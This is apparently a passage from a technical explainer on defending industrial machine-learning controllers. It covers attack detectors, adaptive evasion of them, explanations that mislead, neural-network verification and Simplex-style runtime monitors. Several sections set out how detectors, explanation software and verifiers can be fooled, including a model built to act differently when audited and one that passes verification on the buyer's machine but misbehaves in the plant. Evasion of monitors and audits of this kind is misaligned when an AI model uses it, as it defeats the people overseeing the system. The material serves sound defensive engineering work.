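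At one decision a second, there are 86,400 decisions a day. If one in 10,000 is under attack, that is about nine a day, and the detector catches about eight of them. It also raises an alarm on 9% of the other decisions, which is about 7,800 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, if the detector still catches 91% of attacked decisions:

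| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7,800 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 860 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.45%, as in Sharma and colleagues' test | 390 | 1 in 50 |
| 0.009% | 8 | 1 in 2 |

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise at most about one false alarm per 11,000 normal decisions. A test on 10,000 normal inputs is too small to confirm that it meets this limit. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in the test, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on its false-alarm rate, which is more than three times the limit.

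Combining alarms over time can make them much more informative. An alarm from the 91% detector is about ten times as likely during an attack as in normal running, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about ten. If an attack continues from one decision to the next, four alarms in a row raise the odds from 1 in 10,000 to roughly even.

An operator could wait for at least eight alarms in any ten consecutive decisions before declaring an attack. If the errors were independent, this rule would catch about 95% of attacks lasting all ten decisions and raise a false alarm less than once in 70 days.

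Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A plant may spend ten minutes in an unusual but harmless state, such as a restart, and a detector that misclassifies one moment of it will probably misclassify the next. If the 7,800 false alarms all came in ten-minute runs, there would be 13 runs a day, and the eight-in-ten rule would remove none of them. Successive checks by the drone's recurrent detector also use largely the same evidence, because each check reads ten time steps and shares nine of them with the check before.

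Waiting for several alarms also gives the attacker time. An attack on five decisions was usually enough to make the drone fail, and the eight-in-ten rule would almost never catch an attack that short. Requiring five alarms in a row would catch about 62% of such attacks, with a false alarm roughly every two days if errors were independent. Hickling and colleagues note that methods that judge a whole run have higher detection rates than checks on single moments. Those methods help an investigator, but an alarm at the end of the flight comes too late to save the drone. Combining alarms suits slow processes better, because a tank that takes 20 minutes to overflow leaves time to collect evidence.

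### Attackers who know about the detector

The tests of attribution-based detectors on images, the drone and network traffic all used attackers who ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and looks for a change that misleads the main model while keeping the detector's score in its normal range.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors for altered images that they examined. One detector used a separate neural network to recognise attacks. It caught 98% of attacks on handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about it, but none when the attacker did. The informed attacker needed changes only about 10% larger on average to avoid it. Attacks designed on a similar detector often worked on the real one, so the attacker did not always need the detector's parameters.

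The least effective designs in that study used a neural network to look for attacks, as Fidel and colleagues, Hickling and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all do. Adding randomness to the main network worked best. On photographs, it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them.

The linear detector shows why a second check may weaken an attack only slightly. Suppose an attack detector monitors another weighted sum of the same 52 readings, using equal-sized weights, and the signs of the two sets of weights match for 30 sensors and differ for 22. An attacker who leaves eight of the 30 alone and moves the other 44 readings by 0.1 standard deviations each, in the direction that raises the score, can raise it by 0.22 instead of the full 0.26 without changing the second sum. With many inputs, an attacker can usually choose from many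 harmful changes, and a second check rules out only some of them.

Fidel and colleagues left adapted attacks to future work and noted that such attacks would not be simple, because the SHAP calculation does not provide a gradient. The lack of a gradient is weak protection, since defensive distillation also hid the gradients in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, and an attack designed on a substitute model defeated it.

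Tramèr (2021) proves a more general limit in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a diagnostic model with a built-in detector diagnoses every true reading correctly and, for every altered reading within 0.1 of a true one, either gives the right diagnosis or raises an alarm.

This system could be turned into a model that always gives the right diagnosis for changes of up to 0.05. Whenever a reading raises an alarm, the model would search within 0.05 of it for one that does not. The search must succeed, because the true reading lies within that distance and raises no alarm. Any reading it finds is within 0.1 of the true one, so the system diagnoses it correctly.

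The search would usually take far too long to be practical, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit today's robust classifiers. If so, a claim to detect changes of up to 0.1 deserves as much scrutiny as a claim to diagnose correctly despite changes of up to 0.05. When Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, 12 had results that implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known, mainly because most of their developers had not tested them against adaptive attackers. One of the other two used attributions. It passed because its claimed performance was modest. It was reported to handle at least 30% of images correctly, while an existing robust classifier handles 55% when the changes are half as large.

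A buyer can use the same test for plant models. Suppose a vendor claims that a diagnostic model for the Tennessee Eastman plant, together with its detector, handles 90% of cases correctly at a budget of 0.12. By Tramèr's theorem, this implies that a classifier with 90% accuracy at 0.06 exists. The best of the defences compared earlier for the TCN kept 76% accuracy at 0.06. The vendor may have made a breakthrough, but more likely nobody has attacked the detector properly.

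### Checking readings against physics

Attribution-based detectors monitor the model, but operators can also check the sensor readings. Suppose a tank with a base area of 2 square metres has an inflow of 10 litres a second and an outflow of 8. The level should rise by 1 millimetre a second. If the reported level stays constant, the discrepancy reaches 6 centimetres after a minute, well above the noise of an ordinary level sensor.

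Small errors also add up in such a check. If the inflow meter reads 1% too high, the calculated level drifts from the real one by 3 millimetres a minute, or 18 centimetres an hour. Engineers therefore have to tolerate some drift or correct for it regularly. An attacker could hide a slow change within that tolerance, so the check only limits how quickly someone can falsify the level.

A physical check has practical advantages over a pattern of attributions. Its alarm identifies the relation that failed, so an operator can send someone to read the gauge on the tank. It needs no examples of attacks and does not depend on how the diagnostic model works. To evade it, an attacker has to falsify the level and flow readings consistently, which may mean taking over several PLCs.

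An independent sensor helps in a similar way, provided its signal travels by a separate route. A reading the attacker cannot change adds new information, which makes both detection and diagnosis easier. This is consistent with Tramèr's result, which compares the two tasks when both use the same information.

Attributions might help detect some attacks that physical checks miss. If someone puts a coloured patch in front of a robot's camera, the camera records the scene accurately and no physical law is broken. The same is true of attacks like the one on KataGo. An attribution-based detector could in principle detect that the patch dominates the decision.

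Detectors that learn to predict what should happen next fall between these approaches. Hickling and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Lin and colleagues that predicts the next video frame from earlier frames and the controller's actions, then compares the prediction with the actual frame. It detected between 60% and 100% of attacks, depending on the attack. Hickling and colleagues expect it to work less well in less restricted settings, where the next frame is harder to predict. A learned predictor can also have adversarial weaknesses, unlike a calculation from the size of a tank and two flows.

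None of these studies compared an attribution-based detector with a physical check on the same attacks. For most process plants, physical checks seem the better first investment, because they are easier to understand and an attacker needs more access to evade them. Attributions could then add a second signal in situations the physical checks don't cover.

### Explanations that mislead

A detector based on attributions depends on them faithfully reflecting what the model is doing. An attacker may be able to make them misleading by altering the input or by building the model for that purpose.

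If an alarm score equals the larger of two standardised readings, 2.00 and 1.99, a gradient map assigns all the responsibility to the first reading. If the second rises by 0.02 to 2.01, the score barely changes, but the map now assigns all the responsibility to the second. Shapley values with a baseline of zero change much less in this example, from 1.005 and 0.995 to 1.00 and 1.01.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019) that someone can cause such jumps deliberately. They altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the network's classifications stayed the same, but the attributions became very different. This worked on several attribution methods, including DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a reference input back through the network. Hickling, Sharma and their colleagues used SHAP estimates based on DeepLIFT, so it is little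 reassurance that exact Shapley values stay steady in a simple example.

An intruder could exploit this fragility by making harmless changes that disturb the attributions, setting off false alarms until the operators stopped paying attention. The intruder could also look for a change that misleads the model while keeping its attributions normal, as an adaptive attacker must do anyway.

A dishonest supplier can do more, because it can design the model to mislead the explanation software. To estimate Shapley values, this software often feeds the model artificial inputs that combine some readings from the case being explained with others from different moments. Many of these combinations would never occur in a working plant. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed that a model can detect such inputs and give harmless outputs on them. In their experiments, a model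 could decide real cases solely by race or gender while the explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature.

A supplier could use the same method to hide a plant model's dependence on, say, one maintenance code. An auditor can make this harder by testing the model only on combinations of readings from the plant's own records, or by changing one input at a time in realistic ways and observing the output. An auditor with the model's parameters can also look for the part that recognises artificial inputs, though Goldwasser and colleagues' work on backdoors suggests that inspection isn't always reliable.

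Later reviews cover both attacks on explanations and defences based on them. Sharma and colleagues cite one in which Noppel and Wressnegger argue that explanation methods can be effective defences if they resist manipulation themselves. That condition is hard to meet, and the tests of attribution-based detectors on images, the drone and network traffic did not check whether their explanations met it.

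### Who should see the explanations?

Explanations can help attackers as well as defenders. Based on experiments with several kinds of smart-grid models, Sánchez Collado concludes that explanations can make attacks more effective by reducing the attacker's uncertainty.

The dissertation also tests a moving-target defence for intrusion detectors. Such a defence keeps changing parts of a system so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. In the experiment, it spread importance more evenly across the model's inputs and removed brittle correlations, patterns that hold in the training data but break easily. Sánchez Collado reports that this made the detector significantly more robust without much extra computing.

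Spreading importance across many sensors helps most against an attacker who can alter only a few readings. Suppose a linear model puts a single weight of 2.6 on one sensor. An attacker who moves that sensor by 0.1 standard deviations shifts the score by 0.26. If the model spreads the same total weight evenly over 52 sensors, moving one of them by the same amount shifts the score by only 0.005. But an attacker who can move all 52 can still shift the score by 0.26.

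Withholding explanations to protect a model from attackers also makes security analysts' work harder. In *Explainable AI-based Intrusion Detection System for Industry 5.0*, Khan, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) survey explainable intrusion detection in industry. They warn that explanations can expose a model to attack, but argue that analysts need to understand how it reaches its decisions to stay ahead of attackers. If only one alarm in 50 is real, an analyst given no reasons has to investigate all 50 from scratch.

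Sánchez Collado points out that the EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure. Plants may therefore have to show explanations to outside auditors and to the companies that install their systems. Each additional recipient gives an attacker another place to steal the explanations from.

Keeping explanations secret helps most against an attacker who can submit inputs and see outputs but doesn't have the model's parameters. An explanation returned with each output may show this attacker roughly which readings to change and in which direction. Secrecy does nothing against an attacker with white-box access, who can compute the explanations directly.

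This suggests restricting who can request explanations for inputs of their own choosing, instead of hiding all explanations. An operator needs to know why the controller has just moved a valve, but seldom needs to submit thousands of invented readings. An auditor needs to try invented readings, but can do so under supervision on a copy of the model that isn't connected to the plant's network. Explanations of past decisions still reveal something about the model to anyone who collects enough of them, so the plant should protect those records as carefully as the model's parameters.

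## Can a flaw be ruled out by proof or by a simpler model?

Tests, explanations and attack detectors leave most of a model's possible inputs unexamined. Verification tries to prove mathematically that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. If the proof is correct, no attacker can find an input in that set that breaks those limits. Engineers can also try to avoid hidden flaws by choosing a model simple enough to read.

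### Proving a limit on a single action

Suppose a small learned controller turns two readings, a and b, into a valve movement:

u = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, a − b)

Each "max" is a very common kind of artificial neuron that passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. In normal operation, a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The valve must never move by more than 0.8.

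The quickest method bounds each neuron separately. The first lies between 0.5 and 1.1 and the second between 0.1 and 0.5, so u must lie between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 1.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. These bounds are too loose to prove that u stays within the limit of 0.8. In fact, u can never reach 1.0, because the first neuron reaches 1.1 only when a is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.1 only when a is 0.4. Both neurons are always positive here, so b cancels out and u equals a, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 and is therefore always within the limit.

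A tighter method carries formulas instead of ranges through the network, so b can cancel. If a neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, the method encloses its bent graph between two straight lines. For example, if b could rise to 0.5, the second neuron would switch off whenever b exceeded a. Its output would lie between a − b and (5/6)(a − b + 0.1), and these two lines give the exact range of u, 0.3 to 0.6. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines add up from layer to layer, so the bounds become loose again.

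Tools then split the problem into cases. Halving the ranges of a and b in the original example makes four smaller boxes. Even the quickest method now gives an upper limit of 0.7 for two of them and 0.8 for the other two, which proves the controller safe. A tool can also split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a tool has to rule out most of them in large groups. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

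### From days to seconds

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, a verification tool that they tested on 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice to the pilot. One property they checked requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

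Ten such properties make 186 separate checks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that these originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In that competition, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds for each check. One of them, nnenum, settled many in under two seconds without a graphics processor. The properties held in 139 checks and failed in 47. Faster computers explain part of the gain, but the leading tools have also converged on combining straight-line bounds with case splitting. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows engineers how to repeat the checks in commercial software.

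The competition also covered larger networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on four sets of checks:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Property proved | Property violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 39 | 23 | 0 |
| Predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
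| Classifying small photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |

The remaining-life networks, supplied by Collins Aerospace, are the most similar to the diagnostic models in a plant. Some checks required the prediction to stay stable when between 2 and 16 inputs changed by 5% to 40%. Others required it to move in the right direction as a reading changed, or to stay within an expected range. Six of the seven tools settled all 62 checks. The checks covered much narrower sets of changes than the attacks on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant, which could alter all 1,664 inputs.

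The power-grid checks show that verification can find violations that ordinary attacks miss. The researchers who supplied the checks chose cases in which a simple gradient attack had found no violation, but α,β-CROWN found five. The checks covered properties such as voltage limits and the power flowing through each line.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a model is to verify. α,β-CROWN also settled all 18 checks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those checks allowed only one pixel to change. It did not settle 75 of 200 checks on transformers less than a thousandth of that size. The transformer checks allowed every pixel to change slightly, and transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation.

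Making a network easy to verify can reduce its accuracy. The competition's transformers, which had few layers and were trained on adversarial inputs, classified about 60% and 62% of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary network that Ilyas and colleagues trained. The designs differ, so making the transformers easy to verify doesn't explain the whole gap, but plant operators would not accept a loss near that size.

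In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), one entrant proved many of the transformer checks in about 1.3 seconds each, while most other entrants reached no verdict. This may be a real advance, but the short, nearly constant times would also fit a statistical method, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. One 2025 entrant used such a method for larger networks.

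### Proof over time

A proof about one action does not show that a whole run is safe. To verify a closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states and bounds the actions the controller could take from them. It then computes every state the process could reach next and repeats this for each control step. Any looseness in the bounds enlarges the set for the next step.

In the simple loop with a gain of 0.6, each deviation x becomes 1.1x − 0.6x when the readings are accurate, so it halves at every step. A deviation that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. A tool that bounded 1.1x and 0.6x separately would instead compute a range of −1.7 to 1.7 after one step and about −200 to 200 after ten.

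Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 simulated control tasks. No controller had more than a thousand neurons. The times that three of the tools needed for a proof included:

| Simulated task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Drone reaches a set height within 5 seconds | 33 s | 3,466 s | Not proved |
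| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit for 40 seconds | Not proved | No result | Not proved |

For the drone, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting ranges were a hundredth as wide. Simulations suggested that the controller worked throughout the original ranges, so failing to prove a controller safe doesn't mean it is unsafe.

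The two robot controllers have the same design but different training. The robust one was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the other. The robust training described earlier also helps here because a controller that reacts only slightly to small changes keeps the bounds tight. This comparison covers only one pair of controllers, so the size of the speedup may not be typical.

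Controllers that act often are harder to verify because each action is another step in the calculation. A controller balancing a pole on a cart acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds takes 500 steps. CORA verified this controller only after each starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width. In the spacecraft task, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the safety rule, in which the speed limit depends on the distance from the other spacecraft.

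Closed-loop verification has advanced more slowly than verification of single outputs. The 2026 comparison reused the 12 tasks from 2025, and the verdicts barely changed, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some tasks. The largest controller had 12 inputs, while the networks in the cooling system that Luo and colleagues built had 62 inputs. A proof about that system would also need a model of the building.

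### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Before an opponent exploited the weakness, nobody would have thought to require that KataGo, a Go program, judge rings of stones correctly. For diagnostic models, no formula defines every pattern of readings that a worn bearing can produce, so engineers usually prove instead that the diagnosis stays the same for all small changes to one recorded window of readings. If the original diagnosis is wrong, the proof shows only that it stays wrong under those changes, and the next window needs a separate proof.

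The set of inputs a proof covers matters just as much. The controllers in Sasaki and colleagues' comparison receive the true state of the process, so the proofs don't cover false sensor readings. An engineer can account for an attacker by adding the perturbation budget to the inputs at every step. The earlier calculation of the simple loop's worst deviation, 0.12, is a small proof of this kind. In a larger system, adding the budget makes the sets bigger and the proof harder.

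A closed-loop proof also depends on a model of the process, including the people in it. In one of the 12 tasks, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet a second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two aircraft stay apart as long as the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations. With the same network, the aircraft come dangerously close if the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice.

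Even a technical simplification can change whether a controller passes verification. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into its safe range on time if it acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, can only treat control as continuous, and the controller failed under that assumption. In a real plant, a sticking valve or a different raw material could make the process model wrong long after the proof was finished.

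Rounding can also make a network's output in the plant differ from the output covered by the proof, because different processors may add the network's numbers in different orders. In the 32-bit number format that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned such differences into an attack by building networks whose behaviour changes with the order and precision of the arithmetic, which the networks detect. These networks could mislead every verification tool tested. A dishonest supplier could therefore deliver a network that, much like one with a backdoor, passes verification on the buyer's computer and misbehaves on the plant's. Szász and colleagues also argue that proving limits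 on the installed software's actual output takes much more computation than a proof about exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) takes up the same problem for proofs that rely on a limit on how fast the network's output can change with its input.

Kaulen and colleagues encountered a milder form of the problem in the 2025 competition, where some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one allowing for differences of a millionth. A safety margin is a reasonable remedy for an honestly trained network. If the proven maximum is 0.6 and the limit is 0.8, ordinary rounding is very unlikely to matter. A margin gives much less protection against a network designed to magnify rounding errors.

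The verification tools can also be wrong. One set of checks in the competition contained 50 properties with violations deliberately hidden from ordinary attacks. NeuralSAT, which finished second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the 50 properties as proven, and CORA wrongly reported 18. The winner, α,β-CROWN, found all 50 violations, but its developers had designed the test. A plant could reduce this risk by using two independently written tools, or one that produces a proof for separate software to check. Kaulen and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

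### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues for replacing opaque models with ones that people can read. An explanation that matched an opaque model on every input would make the original unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs. Rudin also disputes that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, a simple model often does as well as a complex one. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as a commercial score that can draw on more than 130 factors.

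Temperatures, pressures and flows are meaningful measurements, so the argument may apply to many process plants. When Agarwal and colleagues removed more than half of a fault detector's inputs, it became more accurate, although it was still a neural network. The argument is weaker for raw vibration data, where no single sample out of 2,048 means anything to an engineer. A readable model would first need software to compute features such as the strength of the vibration at a bearing's rotation frequency.

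A readable controller might be a short formula, like PID, or a decision tree, in which a series of yes-or-no tests on the readings leads to a "leaf" that specifies an action. Training a good tree directly by trial and error is difficult, so *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) describes a method, VIPER, that copies the behaviour of a trained neural network into a tree.

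VIPER fits a decision tree to recordings of the network's actions and then lets the tree perform the task. The tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided, so VIPER adds what the network would do in those situations to the data and fits a new tree. It gives the most weight to situations where a wrong action would greatly reduce performance.

The researchers tested decision trees on the video game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. Each tree performed as well as the network it had copied. They also proved that the tree for the simplified game never loses and that the tree for the cart is stable. These tasks involve only a few variables, and even the Pong tree received the positions of objects instead of the screen image, so the results don't show that a tree could match a network at running a refinery.

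A tree can only approximate a smooth controller, and a closer approximation needs more leaves. Suppose a tree has to copy the simple loop's gain of 0.6 for deviations between −1 and 1. With eight equal leaves, each covers a range of 0.25 and gives the correct action for the middle of that range. The tree then behaves as if its sensor had an error of up to 0.125, and the deviation may remain as large as 0.15, where the formula would bring it to zero. With 64 leaves, the remaining deviation falls to at most about 0.02, but an engineer has 64 rules to read. If ten sensors each needed eight ranges in every combination, there would be about a billion leaves. In practice, trees divide the readings only where it matters, but the calculation shows why it is hard for a tree to be accurate, small and broad in scope at once.

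### Readable is not the same as robust

The linear fault score described earlier is fully readable, but an attacker can still shift it by 0.26 with tiny changes to 52 sensors. Trees are weak at the boundaries between leaves, where the smallest change switches the action. In the eight-leaf tree, this changes the action by 0.15. Small changes in the middle of a leaf's range have no effect. Anyone who obtains the tree can see which sensor to alter and by how much.

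Small, simple models are much easier to verify. For the linear score, one line of arithmetic gives the exact worst case. For a tree, the engineer finds every leaf that the permitted readings could reach and compares the actions. If the true deviation is 0.2 and the sensor error is at most 0.1, the reading lies between 0.1 and 0.3. That range covers two leaves of the eight-leaf tree, with corrections of 0.075 and 0.225. No other correction is possible, so the bound is exact. A tree with 64 leaves needs at most 64 such comparisons, while 300 neurons can have up to 10⁹⁰ combinations.

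This advantage disappears if engineers average the outputs of hundreds of trees, as they often do to gain accuracy. Each tree remains readable, but the number of possible leaf combinations grows with the number of trees, much as it does with neurons in a network. A closed-loop proof still needs a model of the process, however simple the controller is.

### Does anyone need to understand the model?

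*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that good evidence of a method's effectiveness can matter more than an account of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism. On this view, plant operators should prefer a neural network that has passed long trials and formal checks to a decision tree that engineers can read but that controls the process less well.

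Readable models may also help less than people expect. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, possibly because the extra detail distracted them.

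London's argument is strong for failures that arise by chance, but weaker when there is an attacker. Unlike aspirin, a controller may face an opponent who searches for situations that its trials missed. Proof answers this objection better than testing does because it covers deliberately chosen inputs, but only for properties that someone thought to state.

Reading a model can suggest properties to prove. An engineer who finds a branch that opens a valve because of the day of the week can see without a specification that something is wrong, remove the branch, and then prove that no remaining branch opens the valve beyond its limit. Engineers can combine reading and proof in this way only when the model is small, which is a good reason to try a small model first and to require the supplier of a larger one to show how much performance it adds.

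Ruling out flaws is often realistic for a controller with a handful of inputs. If a decision tree or formula performs too poorly, engineers may still be able to verify a small network. Ruling them out is usually unrealistic for a diagnostic model with more than a thousand inputs, because people cannot read such a model and current proofs cover only small changes around particular recordings. Its owner therefore has to assume that some flaws remain.

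## How can operators limit the harm from a flaw nobody found?

The usual way to limit the damage from an undiscovered flaw is to let the learned controller act only within bounds that a simpler system enforces. The bounds apply to every action, so the operator doesn't need to know what the flaw is.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The learned controller normally runs the process. A fallback controller can bring the process to a safe state, and is less efficient but simple enough for engineers to understand fully. A monitor checks the process and switches control to the fallback before the process reaches a state from which the fallback can't recover it.

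The fallback doesn't have to do the normal job well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is one predefined manoeuvre, a roll and a pull-up.

The switching rule is harder to design. The monitor must switch while the fallback can still recover the process, but not so early that the plant loses the benefit of the learned controller. For a simple process, engineers can calculate in advance the states from which the fallback is certain to recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this for a rotating arm that balances a pole. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead describes a monitor that repeats the calculation while a vehicle is driving and switches if any position the vehicle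 could reach overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach. This takes much more computing. When the equations are too complicated for either method, engineers can set fixed limits on speed or distance, as Nesti and colleagues did for a small rover.

Nesti and colleagues also ran the neural network under Linux in one section of a chip and kept the monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors in a separate section. An intruder who takes over the network's software therefore doesn't automatically control the monitor. The fallback can also step in if the network's answer arrives late. The researchers report that the fallback helped prevent faults caused by the neural network in both of their test systems.

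Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the fallback controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation, so the fallback can itself be a neural network. In one case study, the design provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft, although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

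### The last moment to close a valve

Suppose a tank with a base area of 2 square metres overflows at a level of 300 centimetres. The inlet delivers at most 20 litres a second, which raises the level by 1 centimetre a second if nothing flows out. The fallback only closes the inlet valve, which takes 30 seconds. If the flow falls steadily during that time, another 300 litres enter and raise the level by 15 centimetres.

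The time left before the fallback must start is:

t = (H − h)/r − T/2

H is the level at which the tank overflows, h is the current level, r is the fastest the level can rise, and T is the valve's closing time. When h is 200 centimetres, this gives 100 − 15 = 85 seconds.

A real monitor needs more margin. If the level can rise by 5 centimetres in the 5 seconds between checks, and the sensor may be wrong by 2 centimetres, the monitor should switch to the fallback once the reading reaches 300 − 15 − 5 − 2 = 278 centimetres.

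This calculation doesn't depend on the learned controller. Even if the controller contained a backdoor or reacted wildly to tiny changes in its inputs, the tank wouldn't overflow, provided the sensor and valve work as assumed.

The drawback is that the learned controller cannot use the top 22 centimetres of the tank. If the valve took two minutes to close, the flow during closing would raise the level by 60 centimetres, and the monitor would have to switch at 233 centimetres. A faster valve could therefore help the plant more than a slightly better model.

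The tank is an easy case because closing the inlet is always safe for it. In a larger plant, closing one vessel's inlet may overfill the vessel that feeds it, so engineers may need a fallback that coordinates several valves.

Operators also have to decide when to return control to the learned controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can switch back and also retrains the neural controller to make it safer. They tested it on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

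Automatic return can lead to repeated switching between the two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make a process unstable. A gap between the two thresholds helps. For example, the tank's monitor could switch to the fallback at 278 centimetres and return control only below 250. But if an attacker caused the problem, automatic return gives the attacker another try, so it is safer to require a person's approval after an unexplained switch.

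### Correcting an action instead of replacing the controller

A safety filter leaves the learned controller in charge but changes any action that would be unsafe. A common version chooses the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. It measures the distance from a safety limit, here called headroom, and requires that:

headroom after the action ≥ (1 − γ) × headroom now

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the process may approach the limit. If a tank has 50 centimetres of headroom and γ is 0.1, the level may rise by at most 5 centimetres in the next step. If the controller's inflow would raise it by 8, the filter cuts the inflow to five-eighths of that amount. That leaves 45 centimetres of headroom, so the level may rise by at most 4.5 centimetres in the following step. The level can therefore approach the limit but never pass it.

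A filter disturbs normal operation less than a full switch, but it needs an accurate prediction of what each action will do. This simple calculation assumes that the valve responds at once, but a filter for a valve that takes 30 seconds to close would have to include that delay. The prediction should also come from something other than the learned model, which supplied it in Luo and colleagues' cooling system.

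### A false reading defeats the monitor too

Suppose an intruder makes the tank's level signal read 20 centimetres too low. The monitor switches when the reading reaches 278, but by then the real level is about 298. The level would rise another 15 centimetres while the valve closes, so about 260 litres spill. If the intruder holds the reading at 200, the monitor never switches. A filter that uses the same signal fails too, because it overestimates the space left in the tank.

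Running the monitor on a separate computer does not solve this problem. It protects the monitor's software, but not the readings the monitor receives.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a study of learned control in mobile networks, argues that guarantees for Simplex-style designs have assumed the monitor's measurement errors are zero or random. Engineers can allow for random errors with a margin, such as the 2-centimetre one, or calculate how often they will cause a failure, but an attacker can choose an error that causes a failure every time.

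An independent sensor prevents some of the harm. Suppose a second level sensor has its own wire to the monitor, which uses the higher of the two readings. An intruder who lowers one reading can no longer cause an overflow, but one who raises it can still close the valve and stop production. With three sensors, the monitor can use the middle reading. If only one reading is false, the middle reading is either correct or between two correct ones, so the intruder can't cause an overflow or stop production. This works only if the sensors are separate, because an intruder who compromises a PLC that carries all three signals can falsify every reading.

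A mechanical limit works without a signal. An overflow pipe that can carry 20 litres a second to a safe vessel protects the tank whatever the computers do. A float can cut power to a valve, which a spring then closes. A narrower inlet pipe also helps, because at 10 litres a second the level rises half as fast and gains only 7.5 centimetres while the valve closes. Nobody can alter these devices over the network. But they protect only against dangers that a physical device can limit, and an overflow pipe does not keep the product pure.

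Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, designed a filter for drones that works without knowing which sensors an attacker has falsified, provided the number doesn't exceed a fixed limit. For each group of sensors that could be the unfalsified ones, the filter works out which positions and speeds would fit the group's recent readings. It then chooses, from the actions that are safe for all of those positions and speeds, the one closest to the controller's own. In simulations and flights with a real drone, a sensor attack caused unsafe behaviour without the filter, but the drone stayed safe with it.

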